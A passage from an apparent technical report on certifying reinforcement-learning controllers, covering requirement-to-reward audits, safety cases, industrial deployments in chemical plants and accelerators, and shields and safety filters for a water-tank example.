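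The verification team found the weakness by starting the vehicle where a collision was most likely. Random trials had missed it because few of them start so close to the obstacle. The training record could not have revealed it either, because it shows only average trends in total reward, successes and collisions.

The failure of SR2 is certain. If the mean is 23.48 steps, at least some missions must have exceeded 20.

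It is less clear that the controller failed SR1. The vehicle reached the goal in 144 of the 250 trials, or 57.6 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 64 percent, which includes the required 60. SR1 also doesn't specify whether its probability applies to all missions together or to each type of starting position. If it applies to all missions together, a success rate of 57.6 percent in a rare situation is allowed. If it applies to each type of starting position, the developers have to demonstrate 60 percent near the obstacle too. An assessor would ask them to settle this in the requirement before testing.

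### Auditing the trace from SR1 to SR3

An assessor could follow each requirement from the hazard analysis to the tests without difficulty. The path through the reward is much weaker.

| Requirement | Corresponding reward term | Missing from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Progress towards the goal | The energy limit and the 0.6 |
| SR2 | 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone | The limit of 20 steps |
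| SR3 | 10 for each collision | The limit of 0.1 |

#### Energy

The progress term adds reward for each reduction in distance to the goal and subtracts the same amount if the vehicle retreats. Without discounting, a vehicle that starts 2 metres from the goal receives 2β for reaching it, whether the trip takes 80 steps or 400. Discounting somewhat favours faster trips, but the reward does not change when the energy runs out at step 250. The developers let training episodes continue past that point, to 500 steps, to encourage exploration.

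The policy also cannot observe its energy, because the 48 readings don't include it, so it cannot choose a faster route when little energy is left.

This gap matters because running out of energy is the most common failure. Internal trials end when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy. Since 60.2 percent succeeded and 7.56 percent ended in collisions, about 32 percent must have ended for lack of energy. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 units left, so they took only about 89 steps. Many of the vehicles that ran out of energy were therefore probably stuck or circling rather than a few steps late. Recordings of those runs would show what happened to each vehicle.

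#### Time in unsafe zones

The reward function subtracts 0.1 for the first step in an unsafe zone and 0.1 for the twenty-first, although only the twenty-first violates SR2. The policy has no count of its steps there, so it cannot act more conservatively as it approaches the limit.

The tests don't close this gap, because SR2 sets a limit for each mission while the team reports only an average. A mean of 15.51 steps in unsafe zones over 500 missions is compatible with no violations, or with 369 if those missions each spent 21 steps there and the others almost none. Collisions also lower the average, because a vehicle that crashes early has little time to enter a zone. The team could have fixed this without new runs by counting the recorded missions that exceeded 20 steps.

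#### Collisions

The penalty is 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, so one collision counts as much as 100 unsafe steps. Ignoring discounting, a policy that spends 10 fewer steps in unsafe zones on average can hit the obstacle in an extra 10 percent of missions, the entire collision allowance in SR3, without losing any reward. As with the tank's penalty weights, these values set a trade-off that was never approved in the hazard analysis.

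A collision also ends the mission, which stops the penalties. A vehicle facing more than 100 further steps in unsafe zones would therefore score higher by crashing, again ignoring discounting and any progress it might make. Nothing in the results suggests that the policy learned to do this, but a reviewer could have found the loophole by reading the reward function alone.

SR3 nevertheless has the best evidence of the three. The general verification trials produced 27 collisions in 500 missions, and the 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 7 percent lies below the 10 percent limit. For starts near the obstacle, the interval extends above the limit, so that evidence is inconclusive.

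The limit is lenient. A failure probability of 0.1 is the upper bound of SIL 1 for a function that acts on demand, and a policy that steers continuously would have to meet the stricter targets for failures per hour.

#### Number of trials

The general trials don't establish SR1. The vehicle succeeded in 304 of 500 trials, and the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from about 56.5 to 65.1 percent. A policy with a true success rate of 58 percent could easily have produced the same result.

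Model checking gave a figure of 60.4 percent, but this isn't independent confirmation and doesn't resolve the doubt. The calculation is exact for the model, but the team estimated the model from 5,000 trials. If those trials had given 60.4 percent directly, the confidence interval would still have reached down to about 59 percent. The model also treats some different situations as the same, because it doesn't record details such as whether the obstacle is ahead of the vehicle or behind it. The result is therefore a summary of sampled behaviour, unlike the proofs about trained networks.

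If the true rate is 60.8 percent, the team would need about 14,000 trials to raise the lower end of the interval to 60 percent, which is feasible in a simulator. A better policy would need far fewer trials because its success rate would be further above the limit.

#### Errors in the written record

The paper defines the vehicle's status as 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but its model-checking formulas swap the two numbers. Read literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions and allow the vehicle to reach the goal in at most 10 percent. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the team probably ran the right check and misprinted it.

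The reward formula has a similar problem. It subtracts a cost that is already negative, turning the penalty of 10 into a bonus of 10. The text calls the cost a penalty, and the low collision rate suggests the program applied it as one. Finally, 7.56 percent of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, so either the percentage or the number of trials must be wrong.

These slips are minor in a research paper, but in a safety case the same slips in the program would be systematic failures. An assessor can't tell from the printed formulas which version ran, so the developers would have to supply the exact reward code, the model-checking file and the trial records, each with a version number. Imrie and colleagues do refer readers to a public code repository for details of the networks.

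The example is still useful because Imrie and colleagues published enough detail for this kind of audit. They report no assessment under a functional-safety standard, and the vehicle exists only in the simulator. They plan to repeat the task with a physical robot, which would also test how well the simulator matches reality.

### Safety cases for other learned controllers

#### The Quanser car

An earlier safety case covers a policy that drove a small physical model car, the Quanser QCar. The car has to cross a junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars approach. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) starts with a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and then applies AMLAS to the finished policy.

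Sivakumar used only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS because other researchers had already trained and tested the policy. The case contains 10 of the 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) provides all 34 for a supervised pedestrian detector, in a project that took about two years, according to Sivakumar. Even that detector is a demonstration in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

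The omitted stages include verification, in which a separate team would have tested the policy against the new requirements. The case instead reuses results from the policy's developers. One requirement is that the car avoids collisions in at least 96 percent of runs. The developers had already measured a success rate of 96.2 percent in 1,000 simulated runs, but they counted a run as successful only if the car avoided both collisions and deadlock. This measure is therefore stricter than the requirement, which would tolerate collisions in up to 4 percent of runs. A threshold chosen after the result is also a weaker test than one derived from the hazards.

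Another requirement is that the car performs as expected in every situation within its operating environment. The supporting evidence is a hardware demonstration in which all four scenarios ended safely, which isn't enough to support a claim about every situation.

The trace also has a gap near the top. The hazard analysis produced two safety goals: preventing collisions and preventing unintended acceleration. Sivakumar treats both as ways to avoid collisions. None of the requirements for the learned component mentions unintended acceleration, so an assessor who follows that goal forward finds no test for it.

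The case uses success rates and recorded behaviour as safety evidence, which keeps that evidence separate from the training reward. But only the hazard analysis follows a functional-safety standard, and Sivakumar reports no independent assessment.

#### SAFE-RL

SAFE-RL is a framework in which developers answer questions instead of defending claims. According to *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, conventional safety cases can reinforce bias by starting from the claim that the system is safe. The framework's three goals, which cover readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control, lead to 17 questions. The paper's tally by safety, robustness, generalisability and transparency is 27 because some questions count under more than one heading.

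Three practitioners applied the questions to their own projects, which involved drones keeping a safe distance, drone route planning and small ground vehicles. Two of them had co-written the framework. One question was whether the system can detect situations outside its training. The first practitioner described a statistical measure of how far each observation lies from the training data, with alerts when values pass set thresholds. The second wrote "I don't have a complete answer for this" and then assumed that a detector was already on board. The published table nevertheless marks both answers with a tick.

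Such answers can help a team find gaps early. For certification, someone must also measure how many unfamiliar situations a detector misses, because a description of the detector is only a plan. The study reports no test results against safety requirements, no rewards and no functional-safety assessment.

In an older proposal, Bragg and Habli also outline a safety argument but leave the tests that would support it outside the scope of their paper. The argument has four claims: the system is in a safe configuration, can change its configuration safely, can move safely to a fail-safe state, and is safe once there. The frozen tank policy never changes its own configuration, so most of the work would be in supporting the first claim.

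### Learned controllers in real plants

Industrial deployments provide experience with real valves, sensors and disturbances, which the research examples lack. The longest documented record comes from a Japanese chemical plant where Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, installed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the algorithm had controlled part of the plant for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, officially adopted FKDPP after it had controlled a distillation column for almost a year.

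Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy there rather than on the running plant. They reviewed its control actions, safety and likely energy savings before moving towards autonomous operation in phases. The policy had to balance a stable liquid level, waste-heat recovery and product quality.

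According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the test was planned as part of an industrial safety programme subsidised by Japan's economy ministry. Two people who helped arrange it had served on a committee that wrote guidelines for evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety. An evaluation under such guidelines could contribute to a safety case, but it would not replace an assessment under IEC 61508.

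A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents control the removal of acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa evaluated the agents' reliability on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) describes the same technology as a lightweight agent that exchanges data with the existing control system.

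*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a research deployment in which a learned controller ran a real energy system for three days after a 90-day simulation. Both in simulation and in the plant, the controller kept its storage unit permanently active, switched frequently between charging and discharging, and never used its second combined heat and power unit. The researchers attribute this behaviour mainly to missing forecasts, the weighting and delay of rewards, and a discount factor that gave future rewards too little weight. On the real system, the learned controller also deviated much further from secure supply than a rule-based controller and earned a substantially lower total reward.

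Although the simulator had been calibrated to the plant, the controller did not perform as well on the plant as it had in simulation. The rapid switching resembles the behaviour that R3 forbids in the tank. It had already appeared in simulation, so a test derived from a similar requirement could have flagged it there.

The second deployment was on a particle accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, where automatic protections called interlocks interrupt operation when conditions become unsafe. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), a trained policy adjusted the machine overnight without triggering any interlocks, but beam losses gradually rose at one measuring point. The interlock count would be the same whether the losses had stayed far below the limit or almost reached it. A robustness value would distinguish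 these cases because it reports the smallest remaining margin.

| Deployment | Safety-related check | Performance or reward reported | Functional-safety assessment of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS chemical plant | Engineers reviewed control actions before use | Almost a year of operation | None known |
| Fadhili gas plant | Reliability evaluation on a simulator | Savings in steam and amine | None known |
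| Industrial energy system | Security of supply, worse than with rules | Total reward, also worse than with rules | None known |
| Particle accelerator | No interlocks overnight | Stable beam under changing conditions | None known |

Operating time alone would not fill the last column. Even if nothing dangerous happened at the chemical plant, a year of operation is only about 3 percent of the failure-free time that SIL 1 requires of a continuous controller. Conventional protection may also have prevented accidents that the policy would otherwise have caused. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between simulation studies and industrial use, and says that safety-critical systems still need methods that explicitly guarantee hard limits.

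If a plant keeps its conventional protection, its learned controller probably belongs at usage level C and needs a different kind of evidence. An assessor would want to know how many times per year the protection system intervened before and after the policy took over, and how close the plant came to its limits between interventions. Operators could probably get these figures from the alarm and trip logs they already keep. Steam savings can't replace this evidence, because a policy can save steam by running the plant closer to its limits.

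## Can the safety requirement be moved out of the policy into a separate component?

For a plant like the tank, a small conventional component can enforce R1 to R3 by overruling the learned policy when necessary, so the policy only has to maximise throughput. Engineers can specify, test and certify the component by existing methods because it has no trained parameters. The approach requires an action that reliably makes the plant safe, such as closing the inlet, and some plants have no such action.

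### Control and protection in industry

Process plants have separated control from protection for decades. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip acts when a measurement passes a set point, while an interlock stops an operator or a controller from taking a hazardous action.

HSE does not let designers assume that a control system developed outside the safety standards will fail dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If its failures can place extra demands on the protection system, designers must take those failures into account and keep the two systems independent. IEC 61511, the IEC standard for the process industry, has clauses on the control system's role in protection and on common-cause failures. The American design criteria for nuclear plants, which CustomsMobile reproduces,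 include one titled "Separation of Protection and Control Systems".

The 2005 accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows why the separation matters. Tank 912 was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck. Three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded. The tank also had an independent high-level switch that should have shut the pipeline valves, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to keep its test lever in the working position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and the explosion injured over 40 people, according to *Buncefield*, the account by the regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority.

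*Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* calls for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge, with its own level detection, logic and means of stopping the flow. A stuck gauge would mislead a learned policy just as it misled the staff at Buncefield. The separate system guards against this only if it works, and the report recommends that operators test every part of it regularly.

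### An independent trip

The simplest protective component is a trip that closes the inlet at a fixed level, whatever the policy requests. Suppose the tank now has a slower valve, which needs 2 seconds to close, and a narrower supply pipe, which limits the rise to 2 cm per second. The level can then rise by 4 cm after the closing command, so R1 gives this limit:

```
latest closing command = 90 cm − 2 cm/s · 2 s = 86 cm
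```

R2 is slightly stricter with this valve. The inlet must be closed within 2 seconds of the level reaching 85 cm, so the close command must be sent at 85 cm. A level switch set there satisfies both requirements, and the level peaks at 89 cm.

HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the designer can justify them. Each trip therefore normally stops production until someone has checked the plant, so relying on trips for everyday limits is expensive.

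### A shield for the tank

A shield checks the actions the policy requests and replaces only those that could lead to a violation. The tank shield reads the level once per second, so it has to act earlier than a switch that responds immediately. If it leaves the valve open at one reading, the level may be 2 cm higher at the next. It must close the valve at any reading above 84 cm to satisfy R1, and at any reading above 83 cm to satisfy R2.

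As with the faster valve, R2 and R3 together limit the level at which the valve may open. Engineers can find the new limit by working backwards from 85 cm.

| Seconds since the valve opened | Highest safe level (cm) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 85 | A closing command now still meets R2 |
| 2 | 83 | The valve must stay open for 1 more second |
| 1 | 81 | The valve must stay open for 2 more seconds |
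| 0 | 79 | The valve must stay open for 3 more seconds |

The shield must therefore refuse to open the valve above 79 cm. The whole component fits in a few lines:

```
every second:
    read the level, the valve position and the policy's request
    if the valve is open and the level is above 83:         command "close"
    else if the last switch was less than 3 seconds ago:    leave the valve as it is
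    else if the valve is closed and the level is above 79:  keep it closed
    else:                                                   carry out the request
```

For more complicated requirements, a program can do the backward calculation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) generate shields from temporal-logic formulas. Their program builds a game from the formula and a coarse model of the plant. In each round, the environment makes any change the model allows, and the shield chooses an action. The program finds every state from which the environment could force a violation, and the finished shield blocks any action that might lead to one of those states.

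One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Inflow is at most 2 litres per second, and the valve must hold each position for three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also opens the valve when the tank is nearly empty.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some plant that fits the model could then violate the formula. The shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions before each decision, or correct the decision afterwards. Correcting decisions afterwards also works with a policy that is already frozen.

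### Ranking R3 below R1 and R2

As long as the plant behaves as the model assumes, the shield never has to break R3, because the level cannot pass 83 cm in the first 2 seconds after opening. R1 and R3 can conflict when an assumption fails. For example, an operator might fill the tank by hand, open the valve at a high level and switch to automatic control one second later, at 84 cm. R3 requires the valve to stay open for 2 more seconds. The level could reach 88 cm in that time and 92 cm before the valve has closed, which violates R1. An immediate closing command keeps the level at or below 88 cm but violates R3.

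If R1 to R3 have equal rank, no action is acceptable in this state, and what the shield does depends on a default that some programmer chose. The specification therefore has to state which requirement gives way. One early switch adds a little wear to the valve, while an overflow causes a flood, so the team ranks R3 below the other two:

```
R3:  G[0,T] (switch  →  G(0,3) (no switch, or a closure above 83 cm))
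```

The exception applies only to closing. The code above already checks the level before the timer. The shield should also record each use of the exception, because each use means that the plant has left the conditions assumed in the proof.

### The restored trace

Each requirement now leads to a rule that a reviewer can read.

| Requirement | Rule in the shield | Boundary test | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
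| R1 | Close above 83 cm | Fastest inflow from 83.0 cm | 83 + 2 + 4 = 89 cm at most |
| R2 | Close above 83 cm | May stay open at 83.0, closes at 83.1 | Closing command by 85 cm |
| R2 and R3 together | Do not open above 79 cm | May open at 79.0, stays closed at 79.1 | 79 + 3 · 2 = 85 cm |
| R3 | Hold each position for 3 seconds | Requests after 2 and 3 seconds | Follows from the timer line and the stated exception |

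Testers can also run the shield on all 8,008 inputs with each of the two possible requests, which makes 16,016 cases. The shield also has backward traceability, because every line has a requirement that justifies it.

If the safety team lowers the trip point in R2 to 84 cm, a programmer changes 83 to 82 and 79 to 78 and repeats the affected tests, without retraining the policy. If the team retrains the policy for other reasons, the proof for the shield remains valid because it covers every possible request. The new policy may still trigger the shield more often than the old one.

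Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a railway example in which a proof also leads to a readable rule. A train may accelerate only if it could do so for one control cycle and still brake before the end of its permitted track:

```
x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)  ≤  e
```

Here x is the position, v the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate, T the cycle length and e the end of the track section. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 m/s² and a 1-second cycle, the train needs 241 metres. A learned driver can optimise speed, energy use and comfort within this rule.

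### Backup controllers, predictive filters and barrier functions

A shield built from a game needs a finite model of the plant. Other designs suit plants whose speeds, angles and forces vary continuously.

**Switching to a backup controller.** In a simplex design, the policy runs the plant until the plant is about to leave a safe region, and then a simpler controller takes over. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses this design to keep a simulated pendulum within about 57 degrees of upright. The backup controller is a one-line rule that pushes against the tilt in proportion to the angle. Before each action, a monitor simulates that action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup controller. If any simulated state breaks the limit, the backup controller takes over. For the tank, the conventional program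 could be the backup, with its levels adjusted for the slower valve.

The **predictive safety filter** in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed backup rule with a plan calculated at run time. The filter passes an action if it can find further actions that lead to a known safe set without breaking a limit. Otherwise it changes the action as little as necessary. In the simplest version, each plan contains the start of a valid plan for the next step, so the filter always has one to fall back on. Wabersich and colleagues point out that a short plan is often enough for safety, as when a car only has to be able to brake, although comfortable driving requires looking much further ahead. In their probabilistic version, the guarantee depends on a bound on the error of the plant model.

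**Control barrier function.** This method limits how fast the plant may approach the edge of the safe region. Suppose the tank has an adjustable inlet that responds instantly. The distance to the limit is h = 90 − level, and the filter enforces this condition:

```
rate of rise  ≤  0.5 · (90 − level)
```

The filter permits a rise of 2 cm per second at 86 cm, 1 cm per second at 88 cm and none at 90 cm. Because 2 cm per second is the physical maximum, the filter has no effect below 86 cm. In each cycle it picks the inflow closest to the policy's request that meets the condition. If the valve is slow, the function also has to include the valve position. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees for continuous time do not automatically hold for controllers that act at intervals or with delay. The tank shield's limit for R1 fell from 86 to 84 cm for the same reason.

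### TR 5469 on supervision functions

Clause 10 of TR 5469 favours these architectures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a system that tolerates a failure without losing its safety properties is preferable to one that relies on better AI alone. The clause lists three options, any of which may be enough: a backup without AI (which may simply cut the power), a supervision function that limits the AI's actions, or several networks whose outputs the system compares or combines.

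The report calls the supervised arrangement a "safety cage" and warns against limits that are too tight, because they lead the AI component to imitate the limiter. A tank shield that closed the valve at 71 cm and reopened it at 70 cm would be safe, but it would leave the policy almost no control over the valve.

The opposite mistake is to set a limit that ignores the plant's dynamics. Closing the valve at 90 cm would be too late because the level keeps rising for 2 seconds. The clause therefore requires the monitor to act while the backup can still reach a safe state. It recommends barrier functions for such plants but notes that they do not actively return the plant to safer conditions. It suggests using them to detect when a conventional controller should take over.

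A monitor may contain AI, but then the team has to justify the monitor's independence from the main system. Redundant networks raise the same concern, because three tank policies trained in one faulty simulator could all close the valve too late, and a vote among them would not help. The report suggests using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware to reduce this risk.

### What the separation costs

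#### Plant model and sensors

The proof about the shield, like a proof about the policy, fails if the valve closes more slowly than the model assumes. If closing takes 3 seconds instead of 2, the level can reach 83 + 2 + 6 = 91 cm. Maintenance staff therefore have to measure the closing time regularly.

Sensor errors do similar harm. With the foam from the earlier example, the shield may leave the valve open at a true level of 86 cm, and the level then peaks at 92 cm. *Physical AI* lists several things every safety filter needs, including up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that are possible, and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

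A cautious model avoids some of these failures but restricts the policy. If the railway engineers assume a braking rate of 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the calculated stopping distance rises from 241 to 296 metres. Feng and colleagues address this restriction with shields that relax their limits as measurements accumulate. An adaptive shield is harder to certify than a fixed rule because the assessor also has to accept the statistical method that updates the limits.

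#### Common-cause failures

Suppose the level sensor sticks at a low reading once in ten years. If the policy and the shield share it, both leave the valve open and the tank overflows each time. If a separate level switch operates a separate valve and fails once in 100 demands, the same fault leads to an overflow only once in 1,000 years. HSE also asks designers to examine shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures. For example, a technician who makes the same calibration mistake on the sensor and the switch can cause both to fail together.

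#### Demand rate

A policy that maximises throughput tends to keep the tank as full as the shield allows. If the shield has to close the valve once an hour, it must meet the hourly failure targets instead of the low-demand ones.

The team can add an independent trip at 85 cm that is meant to act only when the shield fails. But the existing shield lets the level rise to 89 cm while the valve closes, which would set off the trip in normal operation. To keep the peak at 84 cm, the shield has to close the valve above 78 cm instead of 83 cm, which reduces the usable tank height by 5 cm.

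The layers also affect the policy's usage level in TR 5469. Level C requires the team to show how often the policy will cause demands on the trip. The team can avoid this by designing the trip to meet the hourly targets even if the policy requests "open" every second, and by giving it its own sensor, its own logic and a valve that can withstand that many closures. The trip then remains dependable however the policy behaves, which is a reasonable basis for claiming level D.

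#### Reliance on the shield

A policy trained with a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, some with run-time protection and some without, and tested them under both conditions. In the simulated spacecraft docking tests, the protection enforced speed limits.

| Task and training | Success with protection | Success without protection |
|---|---|---|
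| 2D docking, no penalty for interventions | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty for interventions | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

Whether an agent became dependent on the protection varied with the random seed, and penalising interventions made dependence less likely. Agents trained without protection but penalised for violations were consistently among the best when tested without protection.

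A policy that depends on its shield can still be part of a safe system, provided that the shield is always active. Alshiekh and colleagues state that a shield which corrects the policy's actions must remain active after training. For the tank, the plant's rules would have to forbid running the policy while the shield is out of service. The team should also run the policy without the shield in the simulator and count the violations, to see how much the policy depends on the shield. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a pendulum experiment in which the protection intervened on 80.6 percent of steps, so the learned policy contributed little.

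### Results from recent shields and filters

Filters reduce violations sharply in most published tests. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), unfiltered policies broke a constraint in 0.6 to 7.0 percent of episodes, while filtered policies broke none as long as the plant matched the model. *FAITH* (2026) reports that only 21.5 percent of unfiltered runs were safe in one environment. In another test, a policy trained through a fixed learned filter was safe in every run. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an unshielded agent that reached a reasonable reward but slid into lava throughout training. Two shields that tolerated a small risk left only a few violations.

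Some safety filters prevent more violations than others. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, tested two on a simulated car. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the current state was safe, and some violations remained. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Using a neural network to judge safety also brings back the problem of certifying a learned component, which the separation was supposed to remove. Oh and colleagues used learned components because calculating the safe region exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables.

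They also prove that a filter need not reduce performance in the long run if it changes an action only when that action would take the system out of the largest possible safe region. A policy trained and used with the same filter of this kind can achieve as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. The tank shield is such a filter if the real plant can do everything that its model allows.

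Real filters are often more restrictive. In the predictive-control study, the original acceptance test passed 4.4 percent of a robot arm's proposed plans, so the filter mostly kept to its earlier plans. A more tolerant test raised the share to 97.1 percent. In *FAITH*, return fell when the policy had not trained through the filter. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward dropped when the shield changed and recovered as the policy adapted. A tank team that adjusts its shield after installation cannot count on this recovery, because the policy's parameters are frozen.

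A filter can also improve performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a filter reduced a drifting car's average sideways error by 26 percent.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle for these systems. The robot-arm policy and its filter together took 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5.7 to 39 milliseconds for full predictive control. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter on a real vehicle needed about 3 milliseconds. The filter kept a human driver on an oval track by slowing the car before bends and correcting the steering.

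*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports that a learned policy alone strayed up to 1.91 metres from its path in tests on a real machine. The paper adds a predictive filter because the policy cannot guarantee by itself that the constraints are met.

### Plants without a simple safe action

The tank is an easy case because closing one valve removes the hazard and the tank can stay in that state indefinitely. HSE calls such measures passive and contrasts them with active ones, which have to keep working. A chemical reactor that generates its own heat may need emergency cooling or an injected inhibitor. Protection then depends on pumps, power and supplies, which must be as dependable as the safety function requires.

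Even the tank no longer has a simple safe action if it supplies cooling water to such a reactor. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow but eventually cuts off the cooling. The protective component would have to keep the level between two limits, and if a pipe broke, there might be no valve position that met both.

A drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors, and a car in fast traffic may cause a collision by stopping. Both need a backup controller that can bring them to a safe place. If that controller has to handle wind, obstacles and other vehicles, certifying it may be nearly as hard as certifying the policy.

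The separation can also fail when the shield depends on learned perception. A shield that brakes for pedestrians has to detect them, and if only a neural network can do so reliably, that network becomes part of the safety function. An independent distance sensor can support a simpler rule, such as braking for any object in the lane, but the car will then also brake for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.
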